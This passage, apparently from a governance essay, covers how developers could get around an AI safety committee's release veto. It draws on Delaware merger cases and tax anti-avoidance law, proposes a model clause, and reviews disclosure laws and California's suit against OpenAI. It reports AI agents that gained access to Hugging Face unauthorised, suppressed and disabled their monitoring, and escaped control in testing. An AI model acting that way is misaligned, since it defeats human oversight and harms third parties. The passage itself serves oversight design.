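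The judge did find that the investors' clause covered one step, the issue of the new shares after the merger. But the charter let CIBC waive the investors' vote unless the waiver would reduce their "financial or economic rights", and he thought this limit too unclear to prevent the waiver. CIBC, which wanted the deal, could therefore waive the veto over it. A safety veto would have the same flaw if management could declare an exception for its own launch.

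The ruling was preliminary, though the Supreme Court later affirmed the result. Business Law Today calls investors caught this way "Benchmarked" and warns that leaving out "including by merger or otherwise" can leave them without any of their protective provisions. Delaware judges refuse to presume the rights of preferred stock. A court might read a safety committee's powers more generously, but a drafter can't rely on that. If a veto covers only releases "by the company", the developer could merge with a start-up whose app is already on sale and connect the app to the unreviewed model.

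### Lawful steps taken for an unfair purpose

Delaware courts can also block a step that complies with every rule. In 1971, dissident shareholders of Chris-Craft Industries planned to challenge the directors at the annual meeting, which the bylaws set for 11 January 1972. Two days after the dissidents filed with the securities regulator, the directors moved the meeting to 8 December 1971, cutting the dissidents' campaign by 34 days. The new corporate statute allowed this, but in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1971) the Delaware Supreme Court restored the January date because the directors had acted to keep themselves in office. Strine applied the principle from this judgment against Conrad Black in the Hollinger case.

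*An Entirely Fair Transaction Might Still Be Inequitable or Unjustified* (Faegre Drinker, 2021) explains that Delaware judges now test directors' actions twice, first for legal authority and then for fairness. A party that loses on the wording of a veto may therefore still be able to argue that the directors acted unfairly. The Supreme Court expressly left the fairness question open in the Avatex case. In its own case, Benchmark did not rely on its fairness claims when it asked the court to stop the merger.

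A committee should treat this argument as a fallback. The Chris-Craft shareholders had to convince judges that the directors' purpose was improper, and one of the three judges dissented because he thought they had sued too late. The shareholders won only four weeks after suing, but a court can restore a meeting date more easily than it can undo a model's release.

### Purpose tests in tax law

Courts mostly accept the form people choose in company law, but they more often look at what a transaction achieves in tax law, which has two well-developed tools for doing so.

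US courts can use the step-transaction doctrine to treat several formally separate steps as one, and they have developed three tests for when to do so. An AI developer could similarly release a model in steps, opening it to 50 companies in March, 500 in April and the public in May.

| Test | When the three stages count as one release | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | In March the developer had already bound itself to the May launch | The developer can avoid signing anything |
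| End result | The developer planned the public launch from the start | Someone has to prove the plan |
| Mutual interdependence | The March stage would have made little sense alone, for example because the developer had hired 300 support staff for 50 customers | Most first stages make some sense alone |

Under the planning test, the same steps can be lawful for one person and unlawful for another. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), a family exchanged its McDonald's restaurants for shares in McDonald's and sold most of the shares within a year. The US Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it believed the family had originally intended to keep the shares.

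The UK Parliament enacted a general anti-abuse rule for tax in the *Finance Act 2013*. British judges had long held that people could use any lawful means to pay less tax, however contrived. The UK tax authority's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (HMRC, 2020) explains that Parliament rejected this view and limited how far people could go to reduce their tax.

The rule applies only if an arrangement is first a "tax arrangement", meaning it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. This covers a great deal of ordinary planning. The arrangement must then also be "abusive", meaning that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A court considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax law, whether any steps were contrived, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. It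 must also consider any wider arrangements that include those steps.

Lawyers call the second stage a "double reasonableness" test. If nine tax experts in ten think a scheme unreasonable but the tenth disagrees for respectable reasons, the scheme is probably not abusive, because a reasonable person could still defend it. HMRC has the burden of proof and must get an independent panel's opinion before it makes a final decision to apply the rule. The rule has not ended abusive schemes. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), the panel found that a scheme that disguised pay was not a reasonable course of action.

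This high threshold suits a tax authority, which is demanding money from someone who may have followed the law as written. It would be too high for deciding whether a safety committee should look at a model, because a review costs much less than a missed danger. The committee should review a doubtful step when

chance that the step is a dangerous release × harm that review would prevent > cost of review

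If a review costs $2 million in delay and would prevent $40 million of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 5%. Double reasonableness fits the separate question of whether to punish a manager who didn't ask for a review, because someone who lost a job or a bonus over a defensible reading of the clause would have good reason to complain.

British tax law combines specific rules with this general standard. Specific rules are easy to follow, which also makes them easy to plan around, while a general standard is harder to avoid but leaves honest people less certain about what is allowed. The UK standard can also apply to schemes that exploit a defect in a more specific anti-avoidance rule. A veto needs the same combination, with numerical rules for routine decisions and a general provision for steps that nobody foresaw.

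### A model clause

The clause below would bind a developer and its controlled affiliates. The figures are starting points for negotiation.

| Part | Wording | Route it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A release is any step that lets people use a model they could not use before, or lets a model act on a system it could not reach before, whatever the company calls the step. | Previews, tests and internal deployment outside review |
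| Approval | Nobody may release a model until the committee has approved in writing who may use it, how many people that is, and on what conditions. | Stretching one approval to cover later stages |
| Small changes | A changed version counts as a new model once it differs by 10% from the last version the committee approved, on any ability or safety test the committee has listed. | Minor updates that add up |
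| Indirect release | The company may not cause a release directly or indirectly, whether by licence, sale, merger, consolidation, joint venture or otherwise. Steps that together have the effect of a release count as one. | Launches through other companies; splitting |
| Partners | The company may hand a model only to those who accept this clause by contract and bind everyone they supply. | Launches by licensees |
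| Scope | The committee decides whether a step is a release, and may review any other step it chooses. | Management deciding that no review is due |
| File | The committee has ten working days to decide, counted from the day it has every document on its published list. | Late or thin briefings |
| Silence | If the committee has not decided or cannot act, nobody may release the model. After 30 days without a quorum, a reserve panel decides. | Deemed consent and empty seats |
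| Change | Nobody may weaken this clause or replace the committee, whether by resolution, bylaw, merger, consolidation or otherwise, without the committee's consent and 90 days' public notice. | A loosened standard or a dissolved committee |
| Emergency | A named safety officer may restrict or withdraw a model at once, or install a repair that adds no users and no abilities. The officer logs the step and tells the committee within 24 hours. | Exceptions that become the usual path |

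The definition of a release covers both who can use the model and which systems the model can reach, because expanding either can increase the risk. If 30 engineers already use a model in a sandbox and then connect it to the company's live systems, nobody new gains access, but the model can do much more damage.

The clause names licences, mergers and the other forms before adding "or otherwise" because Delaware's courts have enforced clauses written this way and have refused to treat general words alone as covering mergers. The judge in the Benchmark case wrote that a court's drafting advice usually creates a safe harbour (a method that drafters can use knowing it complies) rather than the only permitted method. But he doubted that drafters of preferred stock would be safe if they departed far from that advice.

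A committee that decides its own scope could overreach, for example by claiming authority over subscription prices. Management should therefore be able to appeal to the full board, which would have to give written reasons for overriding the committee.

The clause also needs a secure place in the company's documents. A charter is safer than a board resolution or a bylaw, and Delaware's statute allows a charter to limit the board's powers. But a charter can disappear in a merger, as Avatex's would have. The surviving company normally takes over the other company's contracts, so it is safest to put the clause in both the charter and a contract with an outside party. At OpenAI, that party could be the nonprofit.

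Entrenchment makes a badly drafted clause hard to repair, but the committee can agree to sensible changes. If too few members are left, the reserve panel can consent on the committee's behalf.

### Objections and safe harbours

The first objection is that a veto worded this way is vague, since an engineer may not know whether a new plug-in lets a model "act on a system it could not reach before". Tax advisers have a similar complaint about Britain's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR). International Tax Review's *Insights on the latest UK GAAR Guidance* calls it a paradox that the rule is supposed to be narrow while some of its threshold tests could describe everyday tax planning.

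Advance rulings help with this. The engineer describes the planned step, and a member of the committee's staff answers within, say, three working days. British taxpayers can ask for similar rulings, called clearances, on some transactions. RegFollower reports that HMRC updated its guidance on clearances in December 2025, alongside new anti-avoidance rules on share exchanges. According to Tax Journal, how far a taxpayer can rely on HMRC's answer is a separate practical question. The committee's ruling should bind the committee unless the engineer's description was incomplete or inaccurate.

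Safe harbours save people from having to ask at all. HMRC, for example, treats putting money into a tax-free savings account as plainly outside the anti-abuse rule. A committee could publish a list of steps that it has approved in advance:

- experiments inside a sandbox that the committee's staff have inspected
- access for up to 100 named outside testers, counting everyone who has used any version of the model in the past 12 months
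- new tools for an internal agent, if a person must confirm each action outside the sandbox
- repairs to the software around a model that leave the model itself unchanged

People will plan their work to fit such a list, and some will stop at exactly 100 testers. This is acceptable if the committee is content with 100 testers, so it should set each limit at a level of risk it can accept from everyone. Under the UK rule, if an arrangement follows an established practice that HMRC has accepted, this only "might indicate" that the arrangement isn't abusive. Engineers need a firmer promise, but the committee should be able to withdraw a safe harbour for future steps if a new model makes it dangerous.

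Another objection is that the ten-day review causes delay, which is most disruptive when a company finishes its tests shortly before a planned launch. But that is also when a reader who isn't rushed is most useful.

Over-caution is harder to measure. Employees who fear breaking the clause may refer every trivial change or, worse, put off a repair. HMRC's guidance covers a related problem that tax advisers call "bear traps", meaning tax charges that a straightforward transaction would trigger although nobody would think them appropriate. Someone who takes odd-looking steps to avoid one is generally not abusing the system. Similarly, a committee should not object when a developer separates an urgent repair from a new feature so that the repair can go out at once.

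If the clause depended on motive, disputes over motive would be worse than any of these problems. CMS's *UK Tax Disputes Digest Autumn 2025* (2025) treats evidence as the main issue in disputes under another British tax rule that depends on a company's purpose. The model clause avoids such disputes because the committee only has to decide whether the steps together have the effect of a release.

An effects test will catch some managers who weren't trying to avoid anything, but they only have to send in a file, whereas shopkeepers caught by the law on cash deposits could lose their savings.

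### Six cases

Suppose a developer invites 500 people to a free "research preview" of a new model. This is a release because it lets them use a model they couldn't use before, and it exceeds the safe harbour of 100 testers. Inviting 100 people a month for five months would also exceed it, because the count covers a year. The limit could still be evaded if it counted accounts, since a company invited as one tester could connect the model to its own software and let thousands of employees use it through a single account. The committee's approval should therefore limit the number of people who use the model, not the number of accounts.

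A security patch should go out immediately. If engineers repair only the software around the model, the safe harbour applies. If they have to retrain the model, the safety officer can install the new version under the emergency exception, as long as tests show no new abilities. The fail-closed default would bring back the security hole by restoring the last approved version, so the repair should stay in place, with no increase in users, until the committee decides.

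In the third case, a licensee in another country holds the weights and starts a pilot with 2,000 customers. The clause covers the pilot wherever it takes place, so the licensee needs approval if its contract contains the clause. But a signed promise doesn't stop a company that can run the model on its own, as Microsoft's test in India showed. If the licensee signed its contract before the clause existed, it may not be in breach.

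When an internal agent starts working in the company's live code repositories, it gains access to a system it couldn't reach before. That change needs approval even if the same engineers supervise the agent, unless a person confirms each action.

Now suppose the developer ships five updates, each 2% better than the one before at finding security flaws. The fourth is about 8.2% better than the version the committee last approved, and the fifth passes the limit:

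1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104

The fifth update therefore counts as a new model and needs approval, even though it is only 2% better than the fourth. What management calls a release doesn't affect whether it needs a review, so the first update wouldn't have needed one even if management had sold it as a new product.

In the last case, resignations have left the committee without a quorum, and management wants to launch. The model stays unreleased. The board can fill the seats, or wait 30 days for the reserve panel. The board can still choose new members who will approve the launch, because the "change" provision protects the committee's existence and powers but not its membership. Protecting the membership would require staggered terms or outside appointments.

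### Where the clause still fails

The clause applies only when somebody decides to give access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone at the company deciding to allow it, so a committee would have had no decision to veto. The committee could have made the safe harbour for sandbox experiments conditional on monitoring, but escapes and thefts are security failures, and no definition of a release can prevent them.

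If management sends every document on the list but one contains invented test results, the ten days still start running and the committee may approve the model. The committee can cancel its approval later, but it can't recover weights that the company has already handed over. The clause also doesn't cover employees who leave and build a similar model elsewhere.

Enforcement is uncertain too. A board committee isn't normally a separate legal person, so it may be unable to sue. If the nonprofit holds the contract, it can sue, but its board decides whether to, and may include the people who approved the launch. The contract could require the nonprofit to go to court when the committee asks, and to pay for the committee's own lawyers.

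### The same cases under OpenAI's memorandum

OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General uses a version of the words that decided the Avatex case to protect the nonprofit as holder of the company's Class N shares, which let it appoint the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's approval to change its charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", if the change would disproportionately harm the holder of those shares. However, the paragraphs on the SSC's powers don't mention mergers.

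In the Benchmark case, one clause mentioned mergers, which counted against reading them into the next. OpenAI's lawyers could make the same argument about the SSC. That argument would not be decisive, because the memorandum is an agreement with a state official, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. The committee's approval right also rests on a contract, which would normally survive a merger. The rule that members consider only the mission applies to "any successor committee", so OpenAI couldn't escape it by replacing the SSC.

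| Case | Model clause | Memorandum's published wording |
|---|---|---|
| 500-person preview | Needs approval | The SSC can halt it, but any duty to ask first depends on the unpublished contract |
| Security patch | Goes ahead, with a log if the model changes | No emergency exception |
| Licensee's pilot abroad | Needs approval if the licence contains the clause | An independent licensee is probably not a "controlled affiliate" |
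| Internal agent | Needs approval unless a person confirms each action | The SSC oversees development and can require safeguards, but has no stated power to stop internal use |
| Fifth small update | Needs approval | The SSC can halt it, but no rule adds updates together |
| Release during a vacancy | Stays unreleased | No published rule |

The SSC can halt a release regardless of OpenAI's risk thresholds, so it could stop even a preview or a small update. The model clause borrows this idea by letting the committee review any step it chooses. The published terms lack a mechanism for bringing such steps to the SSC's attention before they happen.

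OpenAI has already accepted a strict filing rule elsewhere in the memorandum. When it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change, the notice has to include all material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, and one that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. No published term gives the SSC the same protection when management briefs it on a model. The contract behind the approval right may include one, and the attorney general's office could check because it is entitled to a copy.

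## Disclosure and reporting rules that reveal circumvention

California's attorney general can learn from the contract what OpenAI must bring to the SSC, but he needs records of individual launches to check whether it does. Most ways of getting around a veto leave traces in a company's server logs, emails and contracts, but outsiders can't see these, and often nobody inside the company compares them.

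### What an outsider needs to see

In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Murati had to ask Kwon what the legal department had decided. If OpenAI had kept a log of decisions about whether a review was needed, recording who made each one and why, she could have looked it up. The lawyers in the Musk trial could also have shown the jury the entry. Such a log has to include decisions that no review was needed.

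Each route around a veto leaves a different trace, so an outsider needs several records.

| Record | Contents | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access register | Every grant of access to a model, inside or outside the company, with the version, date and number of people | Previews that grow into launches; wide internal use of a refused model |
| Log of scope determinations | Each decision on whether a step needs review, who made it and why | Labels that kept a launch away from the committee |
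| Committee calendar | When each paper arrived, when the committee decided, and whether a delegate decided instead | Late briefings; approval by silence |
| Partner list | Who has access or holds weights, and what they may do with them | Launches by licensees |
| Membership record | Appointments, departures, vacancies and members' business ties | Seats filled or left empty before a contested decision |
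| Launch timeline | When the company announced each model, beside the date the committee cleared it | Public dates that raised the cost of refusal |

The records are most useful in combination. Suppose the register lists 40,000 outside users of a model on 3 March, and the calendar shows that the committee received its first paper on that model on 20 March. Neither entry looks odd alone, but together they show that the public had the model at least 17 days before the committee heard about it.

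The membership record should include business ties because they are easy to overlook. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Each runs a business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. These ties don't prove that either man would favour a launch, but outsiders have reason to know about them because the nonprofit's board picks the SSC's members.

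Records of internal use must also be protected from the models, because a register that an agent can edit is not much use for finding out what that agent did. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

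Readers can't tell from a register whether a briefing was honest. If management leaves failed tests out of the committee's papers, the calendar will still show that the papers arrived on time.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has the widest reporting duties now in force in the United States. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders will therefore learn that a company has loosened a standard, but possibly after it has launched a model under the new one.

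The developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer does not have to disclose in it whether or when a committee approved the release.

Developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. The office keeps the summaries confidential, so the public learns little about a model that a company uses only internally.

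Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if the deception reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody.

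New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline for incident reports from January 2027 and create a new state office to receive them. Its other requirements are similar to California's.

The European Union's regulator receives more information. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these obligations. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the EU market, including why they consider its risks acceptable. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code also calls for signatories to assign oversight of these risks, for example to a board committee, which gives the AI Office an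 obvious opportunity to ask what that committee did.

Illinois SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. Audits could be the strongest of these measures because auditors can check what happened inside a company instead of relying on the company's description. How well they detect circumvention will depend on whether auditors can read scope determinations and committee papers or only published documents.

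| Law | Routes it can expose | Routes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A loosened standard, within 30 days; a release without a report; risky internal use, but only to a state office | Decisions that no review was needed; late briefings; announced dates; changes to the committee; what a partner does after the handover |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The same |
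| EU AI Act and code | Previews and updates, because duties follow a model through its life; weak test evidence | Launches outside the EU; the committee's timetable; announced dates |
| Illinois SB 315 | Potentially most routes, if auditors see internal records | Steps nobody recorded; anything a yearly audit finds too late to stop |

The rules in California, New York and the EU address whether a developer has managed the risk. None of them requires the developer to publish whether the right people had a chance to say no, which is what a safety veto depends on. OpenAI must notify California of changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, which partly covers one of the circumvention routes these rules miss, but only for OpenAI.

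### Employees as a source

Employees have so far exposed more of these cases, including the India test, than official reports have. But OpenAI's executives could decline to act when staff warned them about poor monitoring.

SB 53 makes such warnings somewhat harder to suppress. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, and must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They may not retaliate against staff who take the same concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities.

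This protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who knows that a partner has launched an unreviewed model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors and former staff.

Quarterly reporting can also be too slow. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a warning that took three months to reach directors would have been about a model already in use. A safety committee could ask to receive every report from the channel within a day, with the sender's name removed. Some reports would be personal grievances or mistaken alarms, so the committee would need staff to sort them.

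### GPT-5.3-Codex and a binding framework

SB 53 makes a company's published promises legally binding, and the first public dispute over this came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach "High" in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it launched the model (Fortune, 2026).

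The Midas Project said a "High" rating required the framework's safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI had in effect made a scope determination by deciding that a safeguard in its own rules did not cover this model, and it explained its reading in the system card on launch day. Outsiders could dispute the decision because they could read both the rule and the reason, which they could not do with GPT-4 Turbo. But they couldn't tell when OpenAI had settled on that reading. An interpretation that OpenAI wrote down in 2025 would be much more persuasive than one it adopted after the test results came in, and a dated log would show which it was.

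In September, Not For Private Gain still described the breach of law only as something that some had claimed. Its larger complaint was about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and which the group calls a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop development at "Critical" capability and to work with outsiders on evaluations. The newer document lacks the first commitment, and on the second it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

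OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, so it has a reason to promise less there. This isn't necessarily cynical, since a company's lawyers will want a binding document to contain only duties they can define exactly, and OpenAI kept the fuller Preparedness Framework as its policy. But a safety committee that relies on the Preparedness Framework may be relying on the document with less legal force.

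### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled, failed to follow its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. According to the complaint, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

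Much of the complaint's opening is about missing information. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described Bonta's earlier demand for documents as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office also asked people with information to come forward.

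OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also called its effort to understand the problem "extensive and transparent" and said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The denial has some support, because OpenAI has published long technical reports on the breach. On 16 September it also adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents even when their significance is unclear. But OpenAI and other developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according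 to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It makes no direct claim under SB 53, but an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still be relevant. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state also wants orders changing how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

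The lawsuit may reveal more about the SSC than any reporting law does, even though the complaint's opening allegations are about testing and monitoring, not bypassing the SSC. The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the Foundation is a defendant, so the state can ask for the committee's papers in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach.

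The best public evidence on the SSC comes from court testimony. Kolter, who would not discuss the committee's decisions with reporters in 2025, said under oath at the Musk trial that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. He also said that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that management had not pushed back. His testimony shows that the SSC sometimes slows releases, but it doesn't identify the delayed models or the reasons, and it cannot show how many launches the committee never saw.

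Disclosing those two delays doesn't appear to have harmed anyone, which weakens the case for keeping even the totals secret. The agreements that allowed OpenAI's restructuring also require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in its first report when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and what OpenAI had told the committee about the incidents before the Hugging Face breach.

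The last request concerns a decision on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation that led to the breach, but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but it is not public whether anyone told the committee in June. An entry in the committee's calendar would answer that question.

### The four embedded assessors

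On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI signed deals with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the deals as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September.

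Mowshowitz writes that, depending on the assessment, the four can see model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
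| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |

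Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a model had skipped review, there might be no document to prove it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

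Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and can speak only to certain people. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is the most important omission for a safety veto, because an assessor can find every fault in a model's behaviour without learning whether management told the committee about the model.

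Transluce's second assessment, planned to last about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest to such a check. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results influence release decisions. An assessor who compared that information with the SSC's papers could tell whether the committee had received the results that mattered.

The assessors' independence is another concern, because OpenAI chooses them and agrees the scope with them. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that the developer might buy has a potential conflict of interest.

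The strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. They consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason for some caution, but the published limits on access support their main point. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now say less to an assessor.

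OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and calls this a first phase. Nathan Calvin of Encode also thinks the collaborations are reasonable if better ones follow. Giving outsiders full employee access is a security risk, because each extra account gives a thief another way to reach the weights. But an assessor can read committee papers and scope determinations without any access to the weights, so OpenAI could allow this with very little risk to its models.

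### Sampling the log

An auditor can't recheck every decision a company makes, but random sampling works well for a log of scope determinations. Suppose a developer makes 400 determinations in a year, and 5% of them are wrong, so that 20 steps escape a review they should have had. An auditor picks 30 entries at random. The chance that all 30 are correct is about 0.95³⁰, so the chance of finding at least one error is

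1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

One person could check thirty files in perhaps two weeks, and would have roughly a four in five chance of catching a company that is wrong one time in twenty.

| Share of determinations that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 30 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

(The table assumes a long log. In a log of only 400 entries, somewhat smaller samples would do.)

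Even if all 30 sampled entries are correct, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, just as a first release stage without incidents is only weak evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises wrong decisions. If plausible reasons fool the auditor half the time, the chance of finding an error falls from 79% to 53%.

All of this depends on the log being complete. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong decisions are missing because a product manager called the step routine and nobody thought to log them. The log then has 385 entries, five of them wrong, and a sample of 30 will include at least one of those five only about a third of the time. If all 20 are missing, no sample of any size will find them.

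Managers who want to avoid the committee are also the most likely to leave a step out. An auditor therefore also has to start from records that management didn't write for the audit and check them against the log. The servers that run a model record which accounts use it, so the auditor can draw 59 grants of access from those records and look for the log entry for each one. If 5% of grants had no entry, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Financial auditors do something similar when they take delivery notes and check that each sale was entered in the accounts.

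This check fails where a partner runs the model on its own machines, unless the contract lets the auditor inspect those too.

A random sample is also just as likely to include a decision about a new button as one about a flagship model, which matters more. If 30 entries are drawn from 400, each has only a 7.5% chance of being included. It makes sense to examine every decision that gave more than, say, 10,000 people a new or changed model, and to sample the rest.

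### The costs of disclosure

Recording 400 determinations a year takes only 100 hours, at 15 minutes an entry. The larger drawbacks depend on who reads the records.

A company has legitimate reasons to keep its access register and partner list secret, since the register includes models that competitors don't know about and the list identifies customers. It can share the full records only with the committee and the auditor, and publish yearly totals, such as the number of scope determinations, how many went to the committee, how often the committee asked for a delay, and how many models the company announced before clearance. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

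Security is a reason to limit disclosure even further, because a list of who holds a model's weights, or of which research versions run without safeguards, would be very useful to a thief. The auditor can read such a list on the company's premises without taking a copy, but this is slower and makes it harder to get a second opinion.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because an engineer who has to give a reason for every small update will soon paste "no material change" into all of them. To test for this, the committee's own analyst can decide 20 cases a quarter from the facts, without seeing the original answers. If the two sets of answers often differ, either the criteria are unclear or nobody is applying them. The company can reduce the number of explanations required by exempting updates that fall within safe harbours the committee approved in advance.

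Disclosure rules can also lead companies to keep fewer records. The examiner's report on Lehman drew on internal emails about Repo 105, and company lawyers remember such examples. After California's suit, a lawyer at any AI developer might reasonably advise staff to discuss doubtful launches by phone. The log would then contain safe phrases and omit the real reasons. A committee can't do much about phone calls, but it can make a log entry a technical condition of access, so that the servers won't run a model for a new group until somebody has signed a determination. OpenAI's Control Room already blocks output to research jobs without valid permission, so the mechanism exists, at least for internal work.

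A signed reason may still be a poor one. Legal protection for honest mistakes would encourage people to give better reasons. SB 53 has a version of this protection, since its ban on misleading statements exempts a developer's statements if they are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company could similarly promise to discipline staff for missing or false entries but not for judgments that later turn out to be wrong, although some careless decisions would then go unpunished.
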